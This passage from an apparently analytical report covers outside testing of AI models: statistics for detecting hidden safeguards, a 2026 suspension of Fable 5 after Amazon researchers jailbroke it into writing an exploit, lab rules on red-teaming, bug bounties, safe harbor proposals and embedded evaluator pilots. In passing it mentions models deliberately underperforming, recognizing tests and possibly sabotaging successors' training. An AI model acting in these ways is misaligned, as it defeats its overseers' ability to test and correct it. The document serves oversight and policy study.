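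where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 the chance of detection. For 80% and 70%, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37 and the denominator is 0.01, so *n* is about 290. For a fall to 75%, *n* is about 1,090. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the work, because the difference is squared.

A narrow safeguard is harder to detect because it leaves most requests unaffected. The table is based on an assumed drop in success from 80% to 70%, on affected prompts only. The costs are based on the prompt and answer lengths in the previous section's evaluation and Fable 5.2's prices.

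| Share of test prompts affected | Overall success rate | Trials in each group | Cost of both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% to 70% | 290 | $26 |
| Half | 80% to 75% | 1,090 | $96 |
| One in ten | 80% to 79% | 25,600 | $2,250 |

These sums are small, but they are for short questions. If each trial were a long programming job that cost $20, the first row would cost $11,600 and the second $43,600. A tester who sampled ordinary traffic at random would need nearly a million requests to include 290 affected ones, since only 0.03% of requests are affected.

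A bigger obstacle than money is that the calculation needs a normal model for comparison. Fable 5 had its hidden safeguard from the first day, so no customer had answers from an unweakened version, and only Anthropic could run one. A tester could pose the same engineering problem twice, once as part of training a language model and once as part of a weather simulation. A large gap between the results would be suspicious, but the change in wording might also affect the model's performance for innocent reasons.

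In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced more sensitive tests that compare whole answers instead of success rates. They sent the same prompts to commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and to copies running on Meta's published weights, then tested whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. Eleven of the 31 services differed from the original. With about ten answers per prompt, their best test typically detected the changes they studied 77% of the time. The method requires a trustworthy copy of the model, which they had because Llama's weights are public.

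*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* detects changes in a model over time by using prompts for which two next words are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the model then visibly shifts the balance between them. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones. It works best at low temperature, a setting that Anthropic has removed from its newest API version. It also can't show that the first version a tester saw was unmodified.

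*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) was more pessimistic, finding that text-only tests work poorly when a provider makes subtle changes, substitutes models at random or recognizes the test prompts. Many such tests would have missed Fable's safeguard, even without any attempt to evade them, because it acted on one subject and the test questions are usually about others. Customers learned about it because Anthropic disclosed it.

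### The export-control directive of June 12

Two days after the reversal, nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable. The US Commerce Department had ordered the company by letter to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

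The order did not cover American citizens, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) includes the log of a script that had been calling the model about once a minute. Its last successful call was at 9:57 p.m., and the next, at 9:59, failed with an error message recommending Opus 4.8. That customer therefore lost access within 4 hours and 38 minutes of the letter's arrival. Windsurf also got short notice in 2025, but it had more time than this.

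The cause was adversarial testing by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. They had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got around its safeguards, and it identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over a flaw this narrow would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

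Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but the comparison with other models is strong. If a freely available model can do the same, removing Fable protects very little. The government has not published its own technical case.

### How Fable came back

On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a first group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, so buying through a cloud provider gave no protection in this case.

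Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms in ordinary coding. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, staff for joint research, and computing capacity for government tests. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it remained unclear what had resolved the original concern about foreign nationals.

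Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score very low on the first measure. An agreed scale might prevent another sudden withdrawal, but the proposal doesn't require the government to use it.

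OpenAI faced the same pressure. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 in late June to only a small group of approved customers, then opened it more widely in July. For a few weeks, customers needed government approval to use the newest models from both labs. The first organizations to regain access to Mythos were all American, so a safety startup in London or Toronto had to wait longer.

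Customers could immediately switch to Opus 4.8, as the error message suggested, or to another lab's model. Startups that had already set up automatic fallback may still have had failures, because Anthropic designed it for refusals by a classifier, not for a missing model. Customers could expect little compensation, since Anthropic's standard terms exclude liability for suspensions required by law. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed controls to establish the nationality of their own AI users.

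After Fable returned, some users complained that it had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Anthropic had announced that some coding tasks would now fall back to Opus 4.8, which may explain part of this. A tester could have checked for other changes only by comparing Fable's new answers with ones saved from the three days in June when it was first on sale.

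## Rules on adversarial testing and the programs that lift them

Researchers at Amazon ran the test that led to Fable's withdrawal in June. A startup that bypassed the same safeguards from an ordinary account could have lost the account, because labs generally forbid customers to bypass their models' safeguards without permission. Labs give some testers that permission, usually on terms that also cover what they may publish.

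### What the usage policies forbid

Adversarial testers can break a usage policy by asking for something forbidden, such as help with a weapon, or by trying to get past the safeguards that would block the answer. A tester who did neither could learn little beyond how the model responds to permitted use.

Anthropic's usage policy, in the version that took effect in September 2025, prohibits users from bypassing its models' guardrails to obtain harmful outputs "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Anthropic supports using Claude to find weaknesses in a network if the network's owner consents, so a security firm can get the consent it needs from its client. If the client's product is a chatbot that runs on Claude, the client can consent to an attack on its own software, but bypassing Claude's guardrails to obtain harmful outputs also needs Anthropic's authorization.

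OpenAI's contract with API customers also bans bypassing safeguards. Its usage policies of January 2024 made exceptions for testing that OpenAI supports, such as its own red-teaming projects, and for research that follows its Sharing & Publication Policy. In that policy, OpenAI welcomes publications about the models' weaknesses. This wording is more generous than Anthropic's because researchers don't have to ask first. But it isn't clear whether an exception in a policy overrides a ban in the contract, and a startup that sells its test reports can't be sure that OpenAI would count them as research.

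Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* of December 2024 bans "circumvention of abuse protections or safety filters". Google may make exceptions for "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations", or where the public benefit clearly outweighs the harm. Google decides whether an exception applies, so a tester who wrongly relies on one has violated the policy.

Labs enforce these policies largely with classifiers, which can detect what a prompt contains but not why it was sent. Suppose a lab has a million accounts, of which 500 belong to attackers and 100 to honest testers. Its classifier flags 95% of both groups, because they send much the same prompts, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other accounts. The lab then has about 1,570 flagged accounts: 475 attackers, 95 testers and 1,000 ordinary customers. A better classifier would flag fewer ordinary customers, but it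 couldn't stop flagging testers without also missing attackers who send the same prompts. To tell the two groups apart, the lab has to know who its customers are and what they do with the answers. It can't rely on their word that they are testing, since attackers would make the same claim.

### Warnings and bans

The artist Reid Southen lost access to the image generator Midjourney in late 2023 after showing that it could reproduce frames from well-known films. In an IEEE Spectrum article written with the AI critic Gary Marcus, he said that Midjourney banned him after he reported his first results, did not refund his subscription, and banned him again when he opened a new account and reported more. Midjourney also added a warning to its terms that it would pursue users whose infringement cost it money. The second ban also followed published findings, so an automated false alarm is unlikely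 to explain it.

OpenAI's warnings to o1 users in September 2024 seem to have come from a classifier. Users who probed the model's hidden reasoning received emails telling them to stop or risk losing access to o1. Ars Technica reported that one recipient, Marco Figueroa, who ran bug bounties for generative AI at Mozilla, complained that the warning hindered his safety research. Other users said that merely mentioning the model's "reasoning trace" had triggered a warning. The classifier evidently did not distinguish researchers checking the model's reasoning from competitors trying to copy it.

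Neither of these testers ran a startup that depended on the account. A company that runs its product and its tests on the same API account has more to lose from one warning, because the standard terms let a lab suspend the whole organization. Using separate accounts for the two helps only if the lab does not treat them as one customer.

### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) started the debate over such cases with *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They argued that the rules labs use to deter misuse also deter honest testing, because researchers fear losing their accounts or being sued. They asked labs for a two-part safe harbor, a promise not to punish good-faith research that follows stated rules.

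Under the legal part of the proposal, companies would commit not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Software companies have long made similar promises to security researchers. In 2024 Anthropic and Meta had policies of this kind but reserved "final and sole discretion" over what counts as good faith, so a researcher could learn only afterwards whether the promise applied. The proposal would no longer leave that judgment to the company alone.

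The technical part deals with suspensions. A lab could let trusted outsiders, such as universities, vet researchers and vouch for their accounts. It could also tell suspended researchers why they were suspended and give them an independent appeal. Vetting helps before an account is closed but favors people the vetting body already knows. Any suspended researcher could appeal, but the decision may come too late for the research.

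A startup needs the technical protection against account suspension more than the legal protection against lawsuits. Labs have rarely sued testers, but they can suspend an account quickly, which may stop the company's product as well as its research. However, the paper mainly addresses public-interest research, and its model of vetting by universities suits professors better than companies with investors. A startup that publishes its findings and also sells red-teaming software would need the rules to specify whether both activities qualify.

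The paper also compared the policies of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney. It examined whether each company offered researchers special access, bug bounties or a safe harbor, and how it explained and enforced suspensions. Some already ran researcher access programs, but Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute for a safe harbor because the companies chose who got in, the programs were underfunded, and researchers who depended on a company's favor were less independent.

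An accompanying open letter had more than 100 signatories, including researchers and lawyers, when it appeared in March 2024, and later more than 350. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended the safe harbor in its security policy to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the paper describes the scope as still unclear. The word "academic" is a problem for startups, but a safe harbor set in law would not depend on each lab's wording.

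### Flaw reports and bug bounties

A year later, Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025) widened the argument in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They compared AI with software security, where outsiders who find a flaw have standard ways to report it and companies have routines for fixing it. They proposed a common form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programs that cover many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them, and a center to pass reports on to everyone affected. The center matters because a technique that breaks one lab's model often breaks another's, so telling only the first lab leaves the others exposed.

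Labs have mostly preferred bug bounties, which pay for particular flaws under the lab's own rules. In August 2024 Anthropic began an invitation-only program with the bug-bounty company HackerOne that paid up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses safeguards on a wide range of subjects. In May 2025 it raised the maximum to $25,000 for a test of new classifiers. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Applicants had to pass vetting, and a non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

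It is easy to defend keeping a working method of getting weapons advice out of a model secret. But an agreement that covers every finding also keeps the public from learning that the safeguards failed, which could be disclosed without revealing the method. It may also keep a tester from warning another lab whose model has the same flaw, a task the 2025 paper proposed giving to a shared center. Such an agreement can also hurt a startup, which is paid once for its best work but can't show it to other clients.

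For a week in February 2025, Anthropic ran a public adversarial test in which anyone could attack a demonstration version of its classifiers. Participants spent thousands of hours on it, and four passed all eight levels. Anthropic published the result and paid those four a total of $55,000. Inviting attacks posed little risk because the demonstration was separate from Anthropic's commercial service.

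In October 2025, Google separated its reward program for AI vulnerabilities from its general program. The AI program pays for security problems, such as tricking an AI product into leaking a user's data. It excludes jailbreaks and other problems with the content of answers, which Google asks people to report through the product's feedback button. Google's reason is that fixing them takes long-term work on the model rather than a repair to one product. The exclusion is sensible for deciding payments, but it leaves a tester of Google's models without the protection that often comes with a bounty.

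HackerOne tried to fill the gap in January 2026 with a standard text, the *Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*. A company that adopts the text treats good-faith research on its AI systems as authorized, promises not to take legal action over that research, and grants limited exemptions from terms of service that would otherwise forbid it. It also promises to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorized research. The text covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, which limits its protection for startups that test their clients' products. If a bank adopts the text for its chatbot, it agrees not to take legal action against a startup for good-faith testing, but the lab whose model the chatbot runs on has made no such commitment and can still close the account.

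The labs' commitments vary. OpenAI's safe harbor covers some model research. Anthropic pays for jailbreaks within invitation-only programs and requires authorization outside them. Google pays for security flaws in its AI products but not for jailbreaks. None of these commitments clearly protects a for-profit company that attacks a commercial model on its own initiative and publishes the results.

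### Credits, permissions and paid testing

Both OpenAI and Anthropic give outside researchers free use of their models. In 2025, OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year, for work on deploying AI responsibly and on its risks. OpenAI reviewed applications quarterly and particularly encouraged early-stage researchers and those with little institutional funding to apply. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives credits for work on AI safety and alignment.

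These credits are small for a company that tests models as a business. The 250,000-request evaluation described in the section on rate limits would cost $11,000 on GPT-6.2 Astra, or half that in batches, so OpenAI's maximum credit would cover less than a fifth of the batch price. Free credits also don't by themselves permit anything that the usage policy forbids, so a tester who plans to attack safeguards still needs written permission.

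Startups can get much more access to models as contractors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's work with outside assessors before it released models such as GPT-5. Some received early versions of a model, some received versions with fewer safeguards, and several could read the model's raw reasoning, which let them spot cases where it underperformed on purpose. For the release of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods instead of repeating a costly experiment, and changed the experiment in response. OpenAI offers all its assessors payment, API credits or both, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. For-profit companies can take part, and the startup Irregular produced one of the published reports.

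Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published lets the assessor use its own work for research, academic publication and education as long as the use is "not commercial in nature". The excerpts also class the assessor's work product and the terms of the agreement as OpenAI's confidential information.

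A startup that builds a new benchmark while testing an unreleased model could ask to publish a paper about the benchmark, but selling the benchmark to other clients would need OpenAI's separate consent because that would be a commercial use. The startup would do better to build the benchmark before signing the contract, because the contract exempts information the startup can show it already had.

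Another, less restrictive excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a version of the model that OpenAI has made generally available. Researchers who wait for the public release therefore have more freedom, but they lose any chance to influence that release.

### Tests by a rival

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic became the first leading labs to publish tests of each other's models. OpenAI ran its evaluations on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic ran its own on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each gave the other API access with some safeguards relaxed, which ordinary customers don't get.

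Anthropic focused on how models behave in difficult simulated situations, often over long conversations. According to VentureBeat, it said that designing these scenarios involves too many choices for one team to explore every useful idea, and that the tests work better when organizations share what they learn. Anthropic found that o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a factual accuracy test when they were unsure. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and made more mistakes.

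Anthropic's finding in favor of o3 is easier to believe because a rival published it. Testing each other also exposes each lab's model failures to a competitor, which the labs accepted only for models already on sale. OpenAI did not submit GPT-5, which it released between the tests and the publication.

Anthropic revoked OpenAI's commercial access to Claude during the same period. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the two events were unrelated, and Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. A lab can apparently keep permission to test another lab's model despite a dispute over other uses of it, at least when each has something the other wants to examine.

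### What prompts cannot reveal

Auditors would still miss a lot even if they were allowed to send any prompt. Casper and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who sees only a model's answers can find failures but has trouble explaining them or showing that there are no others. An auditor with access to the weights can search for failures more efficiently, study the model's internal activity, and fine-tune it to bring out abilities that don't normally show. Casper and colleagues also called for access to information from outside the model, such as how the lab trained it and what its internal tests found. An auditor who saw the training data for Betley and colleagues' model, which was trained to misbehave only after a trigger, would find the trigger there.

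Apollo Research, a British company that tests models for scheming, also noted that a lab may use a model internally for months before selling it, and that a misaligned model could do serious damage in that time, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, which evaluators can't check by prompting the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. The company sells evaluations and would benefit from deeper access, but METR had made similar arguments before, and sending more prompts would solve none of these problems.

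### METR at Anthropic

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises and examine how it trains its models.

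In October Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, a place to work in its offices, and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. The company wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions with reasons. It compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

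METR's access at Anthropic has exceptions for customer data, legally privileged communications and the architecture of the models, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak because METR also works with other labs, and it considers those details rarely relevant to risk. It can approve sharing them when they are relevant. The METR team works under an enforceable contract, apart from METR colleagues who have other dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks.

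Anthropic sorts evaluators into three levels. At the lowest level, Anthropic decides what an evaluator needs to answer a narrow question and must approve what the evaluator publishes. At the middle level, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but only of information in categories agreed in advance, and the evaluator may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR, at the highest level, has the same publication rights as evaluators at the middle level and much broader access. Every other partner is still at an early stage.

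Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings, but it decides whether a passage falls into a category it can redact, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted. If Anthropic redacted too much, readers would have to rely on METR to tell them.

On October 20, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, which it had agreed to do before the new arrangement. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It also said it did not expect Anthropic's method to reliably reveal a high risk.

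*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes METR's November 5 report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3.

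METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that this time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's right to redact this report covered any non-public information, which is much broader than the agreed categories it announced in October. The work began in August, so METR may have agreed to older terms.

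### The pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's pledge in September by promising evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot OpenAI announced on November 16 "appears much more restrictive". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four partners. Each has its own task and gets the access OpenAI considers necessary for that task.

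Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine the people who control them. The team will study whether training rewards such behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess whether OpenAI's internal tests catch problems such as deception and manipulation.

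Goodfire's work differs in that it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its analysis of the models' internal activity to improve safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) considered this close to contract work for OpenAI, though he was glad of it. He thought all four partners were good choices but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's promise. Transluce agrees about its own part, writing that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

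The table compares the three arrangements whose terms are best documented.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team, with listed exceptions | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected internal tests and past transcripts |
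| What the lab can redact | Information in agreed categories, as Anthropic judges them | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto by Anthropic | Information from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
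| What the evaluator can reveal about the limits | The access it received and its view of redactions | How redactions and refused confirmations affected its conclusions | Requests for access that OpenAI declined, and the effect of restrictions |

OpenAI's rule about staff conversations could matter more than its right to redact. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds other proof, such as a gap in the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but the public still won't learn what the engineer said. The rule does protect OpenAI from rumors and mistaken employees, which is a fair concern when outsiders spend months in an office.

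The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models has no such remedy for the public. Apollo Research argued that outsiders most need to examine these models early, and Transluce will have access to at least one. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the evaluators can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. They can therefore appeal to someone other than the managers whose work they are assessing, although the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure.

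OpenAI can also ask for time before publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI set out for its assessors in September included a chance to fix problems first. Security researchers routinely accept such delays because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The case for waiting is weaker when the finding is that a lab misjudged a risk, since there may be nothing for an attacker to use.

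### Who pays, and who can end it

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November report, though it used free tokens. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce either, but it covers computing costs and provides equipment and a place to work. Refusing fees removes an obvious conflict of interest. It also limits this work to organizations with other funding, and most startups can't lend a lab six people for four months without charging.

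Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, which it has also engaged as an evaluator. It would prefer the money to come from a fund with several contributors or from governments, 春夏冬 reported, but neither source of funding exists yet. Anthropic also requires evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company they assess. A startup whose own product runs on Claude might not meet that requirement, even if it knew more about Claude's faults than anyone else outside Anthropic.

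Some commercial companies can take part. Goodfire, a startup, will study OpenAI's models even though one of its investors, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI. OpenAI's rules include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which may be partly meant for cases like this. But a startup can't get a place just by applying. OpenAI chose partners with established reputations, including several that had worked with it before, and it approves each staff member Transluce sends.

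OpenAI's pilots end on fixed dates, so if it dislikes the results, it can decline to arrange another round rather than terminate a pilot early. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. A tester who hopes to be invited back has a reason to keep the relationship friendly, whatever the contract permits.

Amodei described METR's access to Anthropic as ongoing, which gives METR more time to learn how the company works. A month before the terms appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR is too small for the task and too close socially to Anthropic's staff. The right to publish without a veto answers part of this criticism, because METR could at least tell the public if its access shrank. But that right doesn't require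 Anthropic to continue the access. The comparison with bank examiners fails here, because a bank can't end its examiners' access.

EconoTimes reported that Anthropic aims to propose ways for governments to help such evaluators by mid-December 2026, covering who funds them, what they can see and how they stay independent. Until a government acts on such a proposal, even testers who work inside a lab need the lab's permission to be there.

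## How far dependence on access holds back critical work

METR depends on Anthropic for access but has published doubts about how Anthropic assesses risk. It is harder to know how often testers keep such doubts to themselves, because unpublished findings leave little trace.

The worry that dependence holds back critical work assumes that a lab can withdraw access, that a tester believes the lab might do so in response to criticism, and that the tester therefore changes what it studies, says or publishes. The labs' contracts establish the first point. Evidence for the second has to come from testers, preferably through anonymous surveys or interviews, because anyone who fears a lab has a reason not to say so openly. Evidence for the third could include changes such as dropped projects, early drafts that were harsher than the final report, or milder results from testers who depend on a lab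 than from others who studied the same model.

Dependence can hold back critical work in three ways. A lab may retaliate by cutting off a critic, though proving this would take evidence that it tolerated the same conduct from people who hadn't criticized it. Testers may censor themselves, even if the lab would never punish anyone. And some work is impossible because testers can't get or afford the access it requires, as when a researcher wants to fine-tune GPT-6 Astra. A credible promise not to retaliate would reduce retaliation and self-censorship, but it wouldn't give that researcher access.

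### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

The best-documented precedents come from social media. On August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled the personal accounts of New York University researchers who studied political advertising on its platform. Their project, the NYU Ad Observatory, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads they saw. Facebook said this was scraping (automated data collection), which broke its terms of service. Bloomberg's *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project* (2021) reports that Facebook also cut off the researchers' API access and disabled the project's apps and pages.

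Laura Edelson, who led the project with Damon McCoy, said Facebook cut off their access hours after they told the company they were studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Flux (2021) reported that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got their data through the project also lost access. Edelson and McCoy (2021) wrote in *Facebook is obstructing our work on disinformation. Other researchers could be next* that they had to suspend investigations into Facebook's role in spreading vaccine misinformation and distrust in elections.

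The timing suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it. Facebook had sent the two researchers a cease-and-desist letter shortly before the 2020 election, so its objection predated the January 6 study. But in justifying the cutoff, Facebook wrongly implied that its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required it. Facebook had already acknowledged this mistake when Levine (2021) replied for the agency in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*. He wrote that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that he hoped the company was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims".

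### X's prices and its lawsuit

Twitter, later renamed X, used to give academics free API access to about 10 million tweets a month. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it told them this would end. The new plans cost between $100 and $42,000 a month, and the cheapest provided 10,000 tweets, a thousandth of the free allowance. Lofgren (2024), a member of the US Congress, wrote to X that more than 17,500 academic papers since 2020 had been based on the free API.

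That July, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. X accused it of improperly accessing data and making false claims. A federal judge in California dismissed the case, *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd* (2024), writing that it was "about punishing the defendants for their speech". According to Tech Policy Press' *The future of platform research depends on collective action*, the judge added that X perhaps also wanted to dissuade others. The ruling is better evidence of retaliation than the NYU case because it gives a court's view of the motive, but it concerns a lawsuit rather than a cutoff.

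In September 2023, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers at the request of Reuters. Dang (2023) reported in *Elon Musk's X restructuring curtails disinformation research, spurs legal fears* that 30 projects had been canceled, 47 had stalled and 27 had moved to another platform, for a total of 104. Another 47 continued, some with limited access to new data. Among the respondents, 104 (62%) worried about legal action over their findings or their use of data, although Josephine Lukito, a co-author of the survey, put the share at "about 50 percent, perhaps a little bit more" in CJR's *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* (2023).

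When respondents explained why they had canceled or paused work among the 104 projects, a majority named the API changes, although Tech Policy Press later wrote that most of the researchers cited fear of a lawsuit. Most of the measured damage was therefore work that had become impossible or too expensive, rather than work abandoned out of fear. Botometer, an Indiana University tool that detects automated accounts and that Musk himself had cited, was among the casualties. A former employee told Dang that the company ended free access because it urgently needed revenue, a plausible motive unrelated to critics.

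The survey also contains some evidence of self-censorship. One researcher studying how people on X discuss rape moved the study to another platform, partly because of the legal risk and partly because data collected without the API might not be scientifically valid. Several others asked to remain anonymous. The coalition sent the survey to its own members and to academic mailing lists, so researchers whose work had suffered were probably more likely to answer. The results show widespread harm, but they don't measure what share of all research on X was affected.

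### The end of CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle was a tool for tracking how posts spread on Facebook and other platforms. Facebook bought it in 2016 and for years trained academics and newsrooms to use it and publicized their research. Facebook's parent company, Meta, shut it down on August 14, 2024, and offered the Content Library as a replacement. Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool* argued that Meta did so because the tool's findings were inconvenient. Meta said the replacement gave a fuller picture, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, called it "a very good-faith effort", Michigan Public (2024) reported.

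*Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) reports that the same coalition surveyed people who would be affected and received 36 responses from 34 organizations. Thirty-two respondents expected the shutdown to hinder their work. Eleven had applied for the Content Library, and four had been given access. The sample was small, and the survey took place in May, before the shutdown, so it recorded expectations rather than outcomes.

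Meta allowed only academic and nonprofit institutions to apply for the Content Library, a rule particularly relevant to startups because it excluded commercial organizations. Commercial newsrooms that had used CrowdTangle lost access regardless of what they had published. A company can therefore exclude an entire class of critics while keeping a research program that looks generous.

### How far AI access resembles these cases

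Twitter's free API earned the company nothing directly, so ending it cost little. AI labs sell API access, and a tester with an ordinary account is a paying customer. Testing is also far cheaper than studying X, whose top plan came to $504,000 a year, compared with $11,000 for the 250,000-request evaluation in the section on rate limits. A lab is therefore unlikely to price out basic testing by accident. Labs have also rarely sued testers, so the fear that X's lawsuit caused doesn't directly apply to them.

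The comparison with Twitter and Facebook is closer for special access, such as models with their safeguards off, raw reasoning or unreleased versions. Labs provide this at their own discretion and often for free, as those companies did with their data, and can end it without losing sales. Anthropic says it uses outside evaluators to be publicly accountable for its decisions. That may well be sincere, but Facebook also promoted outside research on its platform for years before it changed course.

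The 27 projects that left X moved mostly to Reddit, TikTok and YouTube, where researchers could still study some of the same questions about public debate. Testers of a particular closed AI model are more exposed in this respect because they have no such substitute. Unlike the academics in these surveys, a startup may also need the same supplier to keep its product running.

### What evaluators have disclosed

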